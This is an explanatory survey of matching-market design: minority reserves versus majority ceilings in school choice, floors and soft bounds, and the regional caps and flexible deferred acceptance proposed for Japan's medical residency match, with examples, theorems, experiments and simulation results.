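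Top trading cycles gives the same result. Student s1 takes a seat at c1 in the first step, which closes the school to s2. Student s2 then points to c2, which points back at her, and s3 has to take c1.

No other matching is stable under this ceiling. Student s1 must get a seat at c1 because she outranks s2 there. Student s2 must then get a seat at c2, where she has the highest priority, and only c1 is left for s3. Any stable mechanism therefore hurts s3, the only minority student.

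The matching is still efficient given the ceiling. Student s1 already has her first choice, so any improvement must leave her at c1. She fills the majority quota there, so s2 cannot do better than c2, and s3 cannot have c2 unless s2 gives it up. Students s2 and s3 would both like to swap, but that would put two majority students at c1. The quota therefore causes this loss, and no mechanism that respects the quota could undo it without harming someone. A district could give s3 her first choice by letting her choose before the others, but one of the majority students would then have no school.

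Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim later observed more generally that if mostly majority students want a school, a ceiling on majority students leaves some of its seats empty. The rejected students then compete for seats elsewhere, possibly at the schools that minority students prefer. A parent in Louisville, Kentucky, sued the school district over such a case, complaining that the school had "plenty of empty seats".

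Kojima's test of a policy is weak, requiring only that if a stronger policy changes the outcome for minority students at all, at least one of them is better off. Pápai (2023) calls this minimal responsiveness in *Axiomatic Affirmative Action Design in School Choice*. No stable mechanism passes this test under either majority quotas or a policy that raises the priority of minority students.

### Minority reserves

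Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013), in *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, proposed replacing majority ceilings with minority reserves. A school with a reserve of *r* seats first admits up to *r* minority applicants in priority order. It then fills its remaining seats with the highest-priority applicants of either type. If too few minority students apply, majority students can take the unfilled reserved seats.

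To compare the two policies, Hafalir and colleagues set each school's reserve equal to its capacity minus its majority ceiling. A ceiling of one majority student at c1 becomes a reserve of one seat. When s1 and s2 apply to c1, no minority student wants the reserved seat, so the school keeps both. Student s2 never applies to c2, and s3 keeps her first choice. Top trading cycles with reserves, in which a school points to minority students until it has filled its reserve, also gives all three students their first choices.

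By their dominance theorem, any matching μ that is stable under the majority ceilings is either also stable under the corresponding reserves or Pareto dominated by a matching that is. Stability under reserves gives minority students precedence for reserved seats but leaves no seat empty if a student wants it. If μ is not stable under the reserves, some majority student wants an empty seat that the ceiling denied her. The proof fills such seats one school at a time, respecting the reserves. Each step helps at least one student and hurts none, so the process must eventually stop, and the resulting matching is stable under the reserves.

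DA with reserves finds the stable matching that every student likes best. The theorem therefore implies that, for any preferences, DA with reserves produces either the same matching as DA with ceilings or one that Pareto dominates it. In the example, the matching under the ceiling is also stable under the reserve, but DA with the reserve finds a better one. DA with reserves is also strategy-proof, and no group of students can make all its members strictly better off by misreporting.

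The theorem compares reserves with ceilings and does not show that reserves are better for minority students than no policy. On that question, Hafalir and colleagues proved only that at least one minority student does as well under DA with reserves as she would without them.

Some minority students can lose from a reserve, as a slight variation on one of their examples shows. Roth's three students again apply to schools a, b and c, which have one seat each. Student 1 ranks the schools b, a, c, and students 2 and 3 rank them a, b, c. If all three schools rank student 2 first, student 1 second and student 3 last, DA gives students 1 and 2 their first choices and student 3 gets c. If students 1 and 3 are the minority and school a reserves its seat for minority students, student 2 moves to the bottom at a, and the priorities become exactly those in Roth's example. As in that example, student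 3's application to a sets off a chain of rejections that leaves her at c and gives students 1 and 2 their second choices.

A reserve does not forbid any matching, so students 1 and 2 can swap, and the outcome is inefficient. With a ceiling of zero majority students at a, DA would produce the same matching, but the ceiling would forbid the swap, so the matching would count as efficient. Asking only whether a mechanism is efficient under its own policy can therefore be misleading, because DA with reserves can be inefficient in this sense and still be at least as good for every student as DA with the corresponding ceilings.

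DA with reserves leaves no minority student worse off than in a stable matching without a policy if every school reserves at least as many seats as minority students fill in that matching. In Roth's example, reserving the one seat at each of the three schools gives students 1 and 3 their first choices and sends student 2 to c. Hafalir and colleagues advise districts to set reserves from past data, because calculating them from the current year's preference lists could give families a reason to misreport their preferences.

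Battal Doğan proposed another remedy in 2016. His mechanism identifies minority students who cause a school to reject a majority student because of a reserve, and are later rejected by that school themselves. It treats some of these minority students as majority students and runs DA again. In the example, this removes student 3's fruitless claim to a and restores the other two students' first choices. According to Pápai, it was the first mechanism to satisfy minimal responsiveness. Applying Kesten's efficiency adjustments directly to DA with reserves does not satisfy it.

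The advantage of reserves is also less clear under top trading cycles. The version with reserves is efficient in the ordinary sense, since any student may take any seat. No group of students can misreport their preferences so that some of them gain and none lose. But this version does not dominate top trading cycles with ceilings. A majority student can use an early trade to get a seat at a school where she has low priority, and a ceiling might have kept that seat for a minority student. Reserving every seat also does not guarantee that all minority students gain, although it does under DA.

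### How large the differences are

Hafalir and colleagues used simulations to see how often these problems arise. Their main set had 1,000 students, a fifth of them minority, and 20 schools with 50 seats each. In the basic comparison, each school either reserved a fifth of its seats for minority students or set a ceiling of four fifths on majority students. In the median run with purely random preferences and priorities, 27 percent of minority students and 52 percent of majority students did better under DA with reserves than under DA with ceilings. When students largely disagreed about which schools were best and schools largely disagreed about which students to admit, ceilings left about 20 percent of minority students worse off than no policy.

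The harm Kojima identified is therefore not rare in this model, but its size depends on how similar students' preferences and schools' priorities are. If all students have the same preferences or all schools have the same priorities, minority students get the same places under both policies. Real families usually agree to some extent about which schools are good, and some countries use one exam to rank applicants everywhere, so the purely random case probably overstates the difference. The simulations also gave minority and majority students the same distribution of preferences, so they leave out schools wanted mainly by majority students, where a ceiling is most likely to leave seats empty.

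The two versions of DA diverge only if a ceiling at some point makes a school reject a majority student while it still has a free seat. Liu (2021), in *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice*, proved that ceilings and reserves lead DA to the same matching when the market has sufficiently many schools. Feng and Liu (2022), in *On the Asymptotic Performance of Affirmative Actions in School Choice*, found a similar equivalence in large markets for the mechanism Boston once used, if students report truthfully. These results are consistent with the dominance theorem, which allows the outcomes to be the same. They suggest that the choice between the policies matters most in small districts, although a limit theorem does not establish whether a particular district is large enough for the equivalence to hold.

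### A laboratory experiment on reserves

The theory assumes that students report truthfully when a mechanism gives them no reason to do otherwise. Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2014), in *Affirmative Action through Minority Reserves*, tested this with 175 undergraduates acting as school applicants. In each group, four majority and two minority students competed for three schools with two seats each. With reserves, each school kept one seat for a minority student. Participants received 12 euros for their first choice, 9 for their second and 6 for their third, plus 3 euros for taking part. Each person played under two of four mechanisms (DA or top trading cycles, with or without reserves) and learned nothing about the others' decisions between the two rounds.

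All six students could get their first choice at once, and every mechanism would have produced this result if they had listed their preferences truthfully. But each student ranked fifth or sixth in priority at her favourite school and first or second at her least favourite, so a cautious participant might be tempted to list a safer school first.

| | DA | DA with reserves | Top trading cycles | Top trading cycles with reserves |
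|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful lists | 39% | 39% | 48% | 34% |
| Average earnings, minority students | €11.99 | €13.23 | €12.71 | €12.96 |
| Average earnings, majority students | €12.10 | €11.79 | €12.70 | €11.90 |
| Stable matchings, ignoring reserves | 35% | 13% | 5% | 12% |
| Stable matchings, taking reserves into account | 39% | 36% | 5% | 24% |

If everyone had submitted truthful lists, each participant would have earned 15 euros. Klijn and colleagues combined the participants' actual lists into many possible groups, and all six students got their first choice in at most about 2 percent of these groups, depending on the mechanism. Reserves helped minority students on average but cost majority students money, although they would have cost nobody anything if the lists had been truthful.

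Behaviour changed most clearly in one of the two minority roles, where reserves guaranteed a participant her favourite school if she listed it first. Under DA, the share of participants in this role who reported truthfully rose from 44 percent without reserves to 76 percent with them. Under top trading cycles, where the guarantee was the same, the share was 58 percent without reserves and 55 percent with them. Majority students showed no sign of becoming more truthful in response to this participant's greater honesty.

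In the published article, Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2016) describe the effect of reserves on stability as positive and the effect on efficiency as "quite disappointing". In the earlier working paper, however, the share of ordinary stable matchings under DA fell from 35 to 13 percent, and the stability measure that takes reserves into account also fell slightly.

This experiment had no ceilings, so it could not test the dominance theorem. A separate experiment by Kawagoe, Matsubae and Takizawa compared ceilings with reserves under DA. Ceilings never led to higher average payoffs than reserves, as the theorem predicts, but reserves did not always help minority students. Both experiments suggest that a district should explain to minority families what a reserve guarantees them, since the benefit depends partly on whether they use it.

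### Hard floors and ceilings

A ceiling on one type does not ensure a mixed school. A school with 100 seats and a ceiling of 50 white students can enrol 50 white students and nobody else. Some districts therefore also set floors for each type. New York's Educational Option schools, for instance, had to take 16 percent of their students from those reading above grade level, 68 percent from those at grade level and 16 percent from those below it.

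In a 2011 draft of *School Choice with Controlled Choice Constraints*, Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues studied floors and ceilings for any number of student types. Their model requires every student to have a place and every school to respect all its limits. They count a student's envy of someone of another type only if the envious student could take that person's seat and the displaced student could move to another school without breaking any limit. This is more lenient than the strict definition of justified envy.

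Even so, a fair matching may not exist. Fairness among students of the same type can also be incompatible with nonwastefulness. Suppose Dina and Emil are of the same type and must each attend school x, y or z. Every school has two seats, and x must enrol at least one student. Dina ranks y first, then z, then x, while Emil ranks z first, then y, then x. Emil has priority at y and Dina has priority at z. At least one of them must attend x, so five matchings are feasible.

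| Dina | Emil | Efficient | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | No | Emil could move to a free seat at z |
| x | z | Yes | Dina has justified envy at z |
| z | x | No | Dina could move to a free seat at y |
| y | x | Yes | Emil has justified envy at y |
| x | x | No | Either could move to a school she or he prefers |

The two efficient matchings are the only ones without waste, and both are unfair. Floors that ignore type cause the same problem, because both students here are of the same type. If each school has only one seat and a third student, of another type, has the lowest priority everywhere, she takes the seat that would otherwise be empty. A student who would have claimed that empty seat then has justified envy toward her, and no matching is fair across types.

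Ehlers and colleagues responded by weakening nonwastefulness. A school may refuse a student's claim to an empty seat if granting it would give another student of the same type justified envy. In the first row of the table, Emil could not take the seat at z because Dina wants it too and has priority there.

Their algorithm finds a matching that meets this weaker condition and is fair within each type. Students apply one at a time, and a school may hold an applicant only if all the students still without a place could be assigned within the limits. If they couldn't, the applicant can still displace a lower-priority student of her own type. After everyone has a place, the algorithm looks for trades, including moves into empty seats, that help some students, harm none, and keep the matching fair within types and within all the limits. It stops at a matching that is not Pareto dominated by any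 other matching meeting the same conditions. The draft calls the procedure a controlled version of DA with an improvement stage. In the published article, Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues (2014) call their algorithm the student exchange algorithm.

The result depends on the order in which students apply. If Dina applies first, she ends up at x and Emil at y, but if Emil applies first, he ends up at x and Dina at z. Both outcomes are inefficient because the student who is not at x could move to a better school with a free seat, but fairness within types prevents this move.

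The algorithm is not strategy-proof. Ehlers and colleagues proved that no strategy-proof mechanism can respect hard floors and ceilings, be fair within types and satisfy the weaker form of nonwastefulness. A district that insists on truthful reporting can fix in advance how many students of each type every school will take and run DA separately for each type, which is fair within types but can leave all students worse off than they would be under another feasible matching. The district can instead use SD and give up fairness.

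### Soft bounds

The same economists also considered treating floors and ceilings as soft bounds. A school then gives the highest priority to students whose type is below its floor, the next highest to those whose type is between its floor and ceiling, and the lowest to those whose type has reached its ceiling. Within each group, the school follows its usual priority order. Only the school's capacity is a firm limit. Minority reserves are a special case where a school has a floor for the minority and no other floors or ceilings.

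DA with soft bounds always produces a fair and nonwasteful matching, where fairness now takes the adjusted priorities into account. Every student likes this matching at least as well as any other with both properties. The mechanism is strategy-proof, and no group of students can misreport so that every member strictly gains. Ehlers and colleagues also showed that every student likes the outcome under soft bounds at least as well as any matching that respects the hard bounds, is nonwasteful, and is fair across types even when a displaced student would have nowhere else to go. However, such a matching may not exist, as the example of Dina and Emil shows, and then the comparison does not apply.

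With soft bounds, Dina goes to y and Emil to z, so both get their first choice. But x gets no students and misses its floor. The students do better here because soft bounds let the district miss its target.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the target is for. If a floor exists to give minority students better access to a school, there is little reason to enforce it when those students would rather go elsewhere. If a court has ordered integration, or if students benefit from classmates of different backgrounds, the district may have good reason to override individual choices. Hard bounds are also practical because anyone can check whether a school has met them. For districts that use soft bounds but want to stay close to their targets, the 2014 article shows that a version of DA in which schools make the offers minimises violations of the bounds among fair matchings. The version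 in which students apply is better for students.

### Ties in diversity priorities

These mechanisms assume that schools rank students strictly, but a school that wants a diverse class may be indifferent between many groups of students. Erdil and Kumano give the example of a school with two seats and six equally qualified applicants, two Asian, two black and two white. The school prefers any mixed pair to any pair of the same type and is otherwise indifferent. No ranking of individual students can express this preference. If one Asian student already has a seat, the school must rank a black student above the other Asian student, but if the other black student has that seat instead, it must rank the same two students in the opposite order.

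Ordinary DA breaks ties between individuals at random. Doing the same with ties between groups can produce an unstable matching, because a school may later want a student it has already rejected. Erdil and Kumano therefore require a school that must choose among equally good groups to choose one that leaves out everyone it has rejected so far. This is always possible if the school's admission rule satisfies two conditions: when some applicants withdraw, those who had been admitted and remain can still be admitted together, and when more students apply, those who had been rejected can still be rejected together. The modified procedure then always produces a stable matching.

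That matching is often Pareto dominated by another stable matching. To find such improvements, Erdil and Kumano extend the stable improvement cycles that Erdil and Ergin developed for ties between individual students. In the new cycles, several students can leave the same school at once. Such a trade may upset the balance of types and make the matching unstable, even if each move would be acceptable on its own. For priorities that combine distributional goals with a ranking of students, they found an algorithm that avoids this problem and quickly reaches a stable matching that no other stable matching Pareto dominates.

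This framework includes ties between individual students, so the incentive problem that Erdil and Ergin found remains. *A Stable and Strategy-Proof* (2025) combines quotas, reserves and bonus points for particular groups in a single scoring rule. Its mechanism is stable and strategy-proof even when students are tied, but it guarantees the stable matching that is best for every student only when there are no ties. A district can thus mix the three policies without losing strategy-proofness, but where a ceiling and a reserve would serve the same purpose, the 2013 theorem is still a reason to prefer the reserve under DA.

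## Regional caps and the Japanese medical match, 2008 to 2018

To keep young doctors from gathering in Japan's big cities, the government imposed a firm cap on each prefecture. Soft bounds would not have worked, because they let a popular hospital keep taking doctors as long as it has free places. Hospitals in a prefecture share its cap, so whether one can take another doctor depends on how many the others have taken.

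Until 2003, the clinical departments of university hospitals in effect decided where new doctors trained. Critics likened the system to a feudal hierarchy, according to *Improving Efficiency in Matching Markets with Regional Caps* (Kamada and Kojima, 2010). The Japan Residency Matching Program replaced it with DA, in which doctors apply to hospitals. Some rural hospitals soon complained that they were losing doctors to the cities. The evidence for this complaint is mixed. A 2009 study by Toyabe found that doctors had become more unevenly spread across regions, and that the imbalance was smaller when residents were left out. But according to the health ministry's paper on the caps, *令和８年度の各都道府県の募集定員上限について* (厚生労働省, 2024), the share of new residents going to the six prefectures with the largest cities fell from 51.3 percent in fiscal 2003, before the new training system began, to between 47.7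 and 48.9 percent in each of the next six years.

Alvin Roth proved in 1986 that a hospital with empty places in one stable matching gets the same doctors in every stable matching (the rural hospital theorem). Switching to another stable mechanism would therefore not have sent more doctors to the hospitals that were short of them. The government changed the limits instead. The new caps first applied to the 2009 match, for doctors who began training in fiscal 2010.

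### Shrinking each hospital to a target

The matching program met the caps by reducing the capacity of individual hospitals. If the hospitals in a prefecture had more places in total than the cap allowed, each received a target roughly in proportion to its size:

target of hospital *h* ≈ capacity of *h* × (prefecture cap ÷ total capacity in the prefecture)

The program then ran ordinary deferred acceptance, using the targets in place of the true capacities. *制約付きマッチングの理論の総説と日本における研修医マッチングへの応用*, Kamada and Kojima's 2021 survey of their own work, puts the total capacity of Tokyo's hospitals at about 1,600 and the cap at about 1,300, so a Tokyo hospital with 16 places would get a target of 13.

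The targets always keep a prefecture within its cap, but they can leave part of the cap unused. Kamada and Kojima show this with a region that has a cap of ten and two hospitals, h1 and h2, with ten places each. Each hospital gets a target of five. Of ten doctors, d1 to d3 will accept only h1, and d4 to d10 only h2. Both hospitals find all ten acceptable and prefer doctors with lower numbers.

Three doctors apply to h1, which keeps them all. Seven apply to h2, which keeps d4 to d8 and rejects d9 and d10 because it has reached its target. These two will not accept h1, so they get no post. The region has eight doctors, two below its cap, and h2 has five empty places and wants to hire both. Giving them posts at h2 would help them and the hospital and harm nobody. The matching is therefore inefficient, whether or not the hospitals' preferences count.

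The example does not require doctors to be unusually selective. In 2009 the average doctor in the Japanese match applied to only 3.3 hospitals. Kamada and Kojima also give a variant in which every doctor finds every hospital acceptable.

They found similar problems in other countries. China's government decided in 2010 to cut the seats in each academic master's programme by about a quarter by 2015, so a popular programme must turn students away even if other programmes have seats to spare. Britain sent its new doctors first to one of 25 regions and then to a hospital within that region, so they had to choose a region before they knew which of its hospitals they could get. Suppose a doctor's first- and third-choice hospitals are in one region and her second choice is in another. If she chooses the region of her first choice but fails to get that hospital, she may end up at her third choice,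 even though her second choice would have preferred her to a doctor it accepted.

### When no matching is stable

Ordinary stability is too strict a standard for a replacement for the Japanese mechanism. Kamada and Kojima's example has two doctors and two hospitals with one place each, all in a single region with a cap of one doctor. Doctor d1 prefers h2 to h1, and d2 prefers h1 to h2. Hospital h1 prefers d1 to d2, and h2 prefers d2 to d1.

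| Matching | Why it is not stable | Efficient for doctors | Stable under caps (target of one at h1, zero at h2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 at h1 | d1 could move to h2, which is empty | No | Yes |
| d1 at h2 | d2 has justified envy at h2 | Yes | No |
| d2 at h2 | d2 could move to h1, which is empty | No | No |
| d2 at h1 | d1 has justified envy at h1 | Yes | No |
| Nobody placed | Either doctor could take a post | No | No |

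Trying to repair the first matching leads to the second, repairing that one leads to the third, then the fourth, and then back to the first. The cap never rules out a move between the two hospitals, because the region's total stays at one.

Kamada and Kojima showed that no mechanism that is strategy-proof for doctors can find a stable matching whenever one exists. Suppose that d1 will accept only h2 and d2 will accept only h1. There are now two stable matchings, one placing only d1 and the other only d2. If the mechanism places d2, then d1 can add h1 to the bottom of her list. She outranks d2 at h1, so placing d2 there would now give her justified envy, and the only stable matching left places her at h2, her first choice. If the mechanism places d1, then d2 can gain in the same way by adding h2.

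In 2017 they proved that these problems arise under every constraint that does more than limit each hospital separately. Only separate limits guarantee a stable matching for all preferences, and only such limits allow a strategy-proof mechanism to find a stable matching whenever one exists.

### Stability under caps

Kamada and Kojima therefore weakened stability, using the targets to decide which complaints count. Suppose that a doctor and a hospital *h* form a blocking pair, so that each wants the other. Their version, called here stability under caps, tolerates the pair only if three conditions hold:

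- The hospital's region has reached its cap.
- The hospital prefers every doctor it has to the one who wants to come.
- The doctor is either outside the region, or works at another hospital *g* in it and her move would not make the numbers more even relative to the targets.

To state the last condition exactly, let *n* be the number of doctors a hospital has and *t* its target. The move does not count as a legitimate complaint if

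*n*ₕ + 1 − *t*ₕ > *n*_g − 1 − *t*_g.

The left side is the new hospital's surplus over its target after the move, and the right side is the old hospital's surplus.

In the example with two doctors, suppose that h1 has a target of one and h2 a target of zero. If d1 is at h1, she would like to move to h2. The move would put h2 one above its target and h1 one below, so the region may refuse it. The matching that places d1 at h1 is then the only one that is stable under caps.

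Any matching that is stable under caps is also efficient for both sides. To see why, suppose that some other feasible matching were at least as good for every doctor and hospital, and better for at least one of them. Every doctor who changes hospital must prefer the new one. Her new hospital must rank her below all the doctors it had before, because otherwise the two would have formed a blocking pair that stability under caps forbids. The hospital would lose by exchanging one of its doctors for her, so it can be no worse off only if it ends up with more doctors than before. A hospital that lost doctors without gaining any would also be worse off. So no hospital shrinks, and at least one grows. Because the new matching is feasible, the growing hospital must have had a free place in the original matching, and its region must have been below its cap. The hospital and one of its new doctors therefore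 already formed a blocking pair in a region below its cap, which stability under caps forbids.

The proof does not use the targets, so it also shows that every matching that meets a still weaker condition, which Kamada and Kojima call weak stability, is efficient for both sides. Under weak stability, a complaint about an empty place counts only if the caps would allow the doctor to fill it while still being counted at her old place. Every matching that is stable under caps for some choice of distributional goals is weakly stable.

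However, the proof relies on counting the hospitals' preferences as well as the doctors'. If only the doctors' preferences counted, hospitals could take fewer doctors or doctors they like less, and the argument would fail.

### Flexible deferred acceptance

Flexible DA always finds a matching that is stable under caps. Kamada and Kojima published the mechanism in the *American Economic Review* in 2015. It needs a target for each hospital and a fixed order of the hospitals in each region. It then works as follows:

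1. A doctor without a provisional post applies to the best hospital on her list that has not yet rejected her.
2. Every hospital in that region reconsiders the doctors who have applied to it and whom it has not rejected. It first holds the best of them, up to its target.
3. If the region still has room under its cap, the hospitals take turns in the fixed order. Each adds its best remaining applicant, one at a time, until the region reaches its cap, the hospitals run out of places or no acceptable applicants remain.
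4. The hospitals reject everyone else, and the procedure returns to the first step. It ends when every doctor has a provisional post or has tried every hospital on her list.

In the example with ten doctors, d1 to d8 fit within the two targets. When d9 applies to h2, the hospital has already reached its target of five. But the region has only eight doctors, so h2 takes d9 in the third step. It takes d10 in the same way, so all ten doctors have posts.

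The targets matter once the cap binds. Suppose an eleventh doctor arrives who will accept only h1 and whom both hospitals rank last. Hospital h1 then has four applicants, within its target, and holds them all. Hospital h2 fills its target of five, and the cap leaves room for only one more doctor, so d10 loses her post. A hospital below its target never has to turn away an acceptable doctor because of the cap. The targets therefore protect a region's less popular hospitals, but only to the extent that doctors want to work there.

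Flexible DA is also group strategy-proof for doctors, meaning that no group of doctors can misreport their preferences and all strictly gain. To prove this, Kamada and Kojima treat each region as a single employer choosing among contracts, each of which names a doctor and a hospital. They show that extra applications never lead this employer to accept a contract it had rejected or to hire fewer doctors in total. Group strategy-proofness then follows from earlier theorems on matching with contracts.

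Another theorem shows that every doctor likes her result under DA without caps at least as well as her result under flexible DA, which she likes at least as well as her result under the Japanese mechanism. This is because hospitals hold the most doctors at each stage under DA without caps and the fewest under the Japanese mechanism, and a doctor who faces fewer rejections does not have to go as far down her list. Therefore, no doctor who has a post under the Japanese mechanism would be left without one under flexible DA.

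The Japanese mechanism is strategy-proof for doctors because it is ordinary DA with smaller capacities, so the case for replacing it rests on efficiency and stability. Hospitals can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under either this mechanism or flexible DA, and Kamada and Kojima did not establish which gives them more reason to do so. In a comment printed with their 2021 survey, the economist Akihiko Matsui warned that flexible DA might make the problem worse. A hospital has little to gain from misreporting in a national market of more than a thousand hospitals, but under a regional cap it may have only a few competitors.

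The order in which hospitals take turns affects the result, but going earlier does not always help a hospital. In one of Kamada and Kojima's examples, a hospital that moves to a later turn gets one doctor whom it may prefer to the two it had before. A larger target can also leave a hospital worse off. These examples give hospitals less reason to lobby for a better turn or target, but they do not show how often one would help.

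### What doctors can still lose

Flexible DA can be inefficient when only the doctors' preferences count. If the caps are too loose to matter, it is the same as ordinary DA, so a market like Roth's three-student example would again leave two doctors each matched to the other's first choice.

Binding caps can also make the outcome wasteful. In the region with a cap of one and a target only at h1, flexible DA places d1 at h1 even though she prefers h2, which is empty and would accept her. The matching is efficient for doctors and hospitals together only because moving d1 to h2 would leave h1 without a doctor. A government that cares about staffing at each hospital may accept this waste, while one that cares only about the regional total has little reason to.

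Efficient matchings can also differ in how many doctors get a post. Suppose two city hospitals, h1 and h2, share a cap of one doctor, and a rural hospital, h3, has one place. Doctor d1 likes h1 best and h3 second, while d2 will accept only h2. Hospitals h1 and h3 will accept only d1, and h2 will accept only d2. Placing d1 at h1 leaves d2 without a post and the rural hospital without a doctor. Placing d1 at h3 and d2 at h2 gives both doctors a post. Both matchings are stable, so the rural hospital theorem fails under regional caps. Both are also efficient for doctors, since d1 prefers the first and d2 the second. With a target of one doctor at h1 and none at h2, flexible DA always chooses the first matching, in which only one doctor gets a post.

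No strategy-proof mechanism can always choose a matching that places the most doctors among those that are stable under caps. Suppose that d2 would also accept h3 as her second choice and that h3 would accept her after d1. Two matchings now place both doctors. One gives d1 her first choice and sends d2 to the rural hospital, and the other does the reverse. Whichever doctor the mechanism sends to the rural hospital can get the city post by striking the rural hospital from her list, because giving her the city post is then the only way to place both doctors.

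A government can still send more doctors to other regions by tightening the urban caps. Kamada and Kojima proved that tightening some regions' caps never reduces the number of doctors flexible DA places in a region whose cap stays the same. The change makes no doctor better off and may make some worse off.

### Repeated rounds of deferred acceptance

Officials and economists often suggested a simpler remedy to Kamada and Kojima. The program would run DA with the targets, move any unused places to other hospitals in the same region, and repeat both steps until it had no more places to move. In the example with ten doctors, this would give d9 and d10 their posts.

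But it would also give doctors a reason to misreport. Suppose a region has a cap of two and two hospitals, each with two places and a target of one. Doctors d1 and d2 both prefer h1 to h2, and both hospitals prefer d1. If both doctors report truthfully, d1 goes to h1 and d2 goes to h2. Both hospitals have met their targets, so the procedure stops after one round. If d2 instead reports that she will accept only h1, she has no post after the first round and h2 has an unused place. The program moves this place to h1, which then hires both doctors, so d2 gets her first choice.

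Flexible DA would place both doctors at h1 without any misreporting. When they both apply there, h1 takes d1 within its target and then d2 as well, because nobody has applied to h2 and the cap leaves room. The Japanese mechanism would instead make d2 apply to her second choice and match her to h2, which gets no doctor under flexible DA. Flexible DA never harms a doctor relative to the Japanese mechanism, but it can harm a hospital.

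### Caps that overlap

Prefecture caps are simple because every hospital belongs to exactly one prefecture. A government might also want to limit the number of doctors in each specialty, and a hospital programme could then fall under several caps at once. In *Stability and strategy-proofness for matching with constraints*, Kamada and Kojima (2018) determined which systems of caps allow a mechanism that is stable under caps and strategy-proof for doctors.

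In their model, a region is any group of hospitals with a common cap, even if the hospitals are not near one another. Instead of targets, each region has a more general ranking of the ways to divide its doctors among its parts. The regions form a hierarchy if, for any two of them, either they share no hospitals or one contains the other. A mechanism with both properties exists if and only if the regions form a hierarchy. In that case, a generalised version of flexible DA has both properties. It first divides the available posts among the largest regions, then among the smaller regions within them, and so on down to single hospitals.

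Caps on prefectures form a hierarchy with caps on the medical districts within them, or with caps on each specialty within each prefecture. A national cap on obstetrics and a cap on Tokyo cannot belong to the same hierarchy, because both cover Tokyo's obstetrics programmes and neither contains the other.

The problem arises in a small market with two doctors, Fumi and Goro, and three programmes: surgery in Tokyo, obstetrics in Tokyo and obstetrics in Osaka. Tokyo may train only one doctor, and the country may train only one obstetrician. Tokyo's authorities would rather fill the surgery post than the obstetrics post, and the obstetrics authority would rather fill the Tokyo post than the Osaka one. Fumi will accept only obstetrics in Osaka. Goro's first choice is obstetrics in Tokyo, and his second is surgery there. Tokyo's obstetrics programme prefers Fumi, and the other two programmes prefer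 Goro.

Two matchings are stable under caps, and whichever one a mechanism chooses, either Fumi or Goro can gain by lying. In the first, Goro gets obstetrics in Tokyo and Fumi gets nothing. In the second, Goro gets surgery in Tokyo and Fumi gets Osaka. If the mechanism chooses the first, Fumi can report that she wants surgery in Tokyo most, then obstetrics in Tokyo, then Osaka. She would then have justified envy of Goro at Tokyo's obstetrics programme, and the only matching that remains stable under caps gives her Osaka. If the mechanism chooses the second, Goro can rank Osaka above surgery in Tokyo. He would then have justified envy of Fumi in Osaka, and the only remaining matching gives him obstetrics in Tokyo.

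The theorem also applies outside medicine. Hungary limits university places by field of study and by whether the state pays the fees. These limits formed a hierarchy until the country changed them in 2007. A school district can use a stable and strategy-proof mechanism to control the balance of social classes in each school, but not to control for both social class and gender.

Overlapping caps still allow efficiency, because weakly stable matchings exist for a wide range of constraints. But a government loses the guarantee that doctors will report their preferences truthfully. In 2021, Kamada and Kojima still did not know whether a strategy-proof mechanism could always find a weakly stable matching under every system of upper limits.

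### How many doctors the change would help

To estimate the gains in Japan, Kamada and Kojima ran a simulation with the published hospital capacities and prefecture caps. They did not have the doctors' actual preference lists, so they generated lists at random.

| Mechanism | Doctors without a post | Respects the caps |
|---|---|---|
| DA without caps | 805 | Not necessarily |
| Flexible DA | 1,010 | Yes |
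| Japanese mechanism | 1,396 | Yes |

According to their 2013 draft, the Japanese mechanism left 591 more doctors unmatched than DA without caps, while flexible DA left 205 more than DA without caps. The rigid targets, rather than the caps themselves, therefore caused nearly two thirds of the additional unmatched cases.

According to the 2021 survey, 996 doctors, or about 12 percent, did strictly better under flexible DA than under the Japanese mechanism. Every doctor who would have had a post under the Japanese mechanism also has one under flexible DA, so about 390 of the 996 gained a post and the other 600 or so got a hospital they preferred. The number of doctors with their first choice rose by more than 500.

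The theorems determine the direction of these effects, but their size depends on the invented preferences. Kamada and Kojima acknowledged in 2021 that the real gains might be too small to justify changing the system, and they asked the authorities to test flexible DA on anonymised lists from past matches.

A more recent study, *Evaluating the Efficiency of Regulation in Matching Markets with Distributional Disparities* (Ikegami, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2025), used real match results but measured efficiency by total welfare, valued in money. The researchers estimated how much doctors and hospitals value each match from the number of graduates each hospital took from each medical school between 2016 and 2019. Salaries can adjust in their model, and rural hospitals do pay residents about $430 a month more than urban ones. They found that small subsidies for certain regions could produce the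 same distribution of doctors as the caps with much higher total welfare. Flexible DA also produced much lower welfare than the best subsidy.

In one of their examples, matching one doctor to a city post is worth 10 and matching her to a rural post is worth 1. For a second doctor, the values are 5 and −1. The government wants one doctor in the rural post. If it imposes a cap that closes the city post, the first doctor takes the rural one and the total value is 1. If it instead pays a subsidy of 1 for the rural post, the first doctor stays in the city, the second accepts the rural post, and the total is 9. A cap takes no account of how much each doctor would lose by leaving the city.

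This does not contradict the theorem that flexible DA is efficient for both sides, because Pareto efficiency does not weigh one doctor's gain against another's loss. The subsidy results depend on the assumption that salaries respond freely to policy, and Ikegami and colleagues had to apply recent salary data to earlier years.

### The Japanese match today

Japan has kept the caps and has not adopted flexible DA. The program still fixes the number of places at each hospital before running DA, as Ikegami and colleagues describe. But since fiscal 2021, each prefecture has decided how many places each of its hospitals may offer, within a cap set by the national ministry. According to 大阪府's *臨床研修医募集定員の決定方法に関する説明会* (2025), for example, Osaka had a cap of 630 for fiscal 2026. It set aside 32 of these places for programmes in which residents spend at least 24 weeks in an area short of doctors. The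 system remains in force under 厚生労働省's *「医師法第十六条の二第一項に規定する臨床研修に関する省令の施行について」の一部改正の概要* (2026), a notice that adjusts how the ministry calculates the caps for fiscal 2027.

The caps have also become tighter. Hospitals offered more than 1.3 places per applicant before the caps existed, and the ministry has since reduced the national ratio to about 1.05. The share of residents in the six most urban prefectures fell from 47.8 percent in fiscal 2010 to 40.2 percent in fiscal 2024. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the share of applicants who got their first choice fell from 71.1 to 62.5 percent, while the share who got any post stayed at around 91 percent. The decline in first-choice matches coincided with the tighter caps, but these figures alone do not show how much of it the caps caused.

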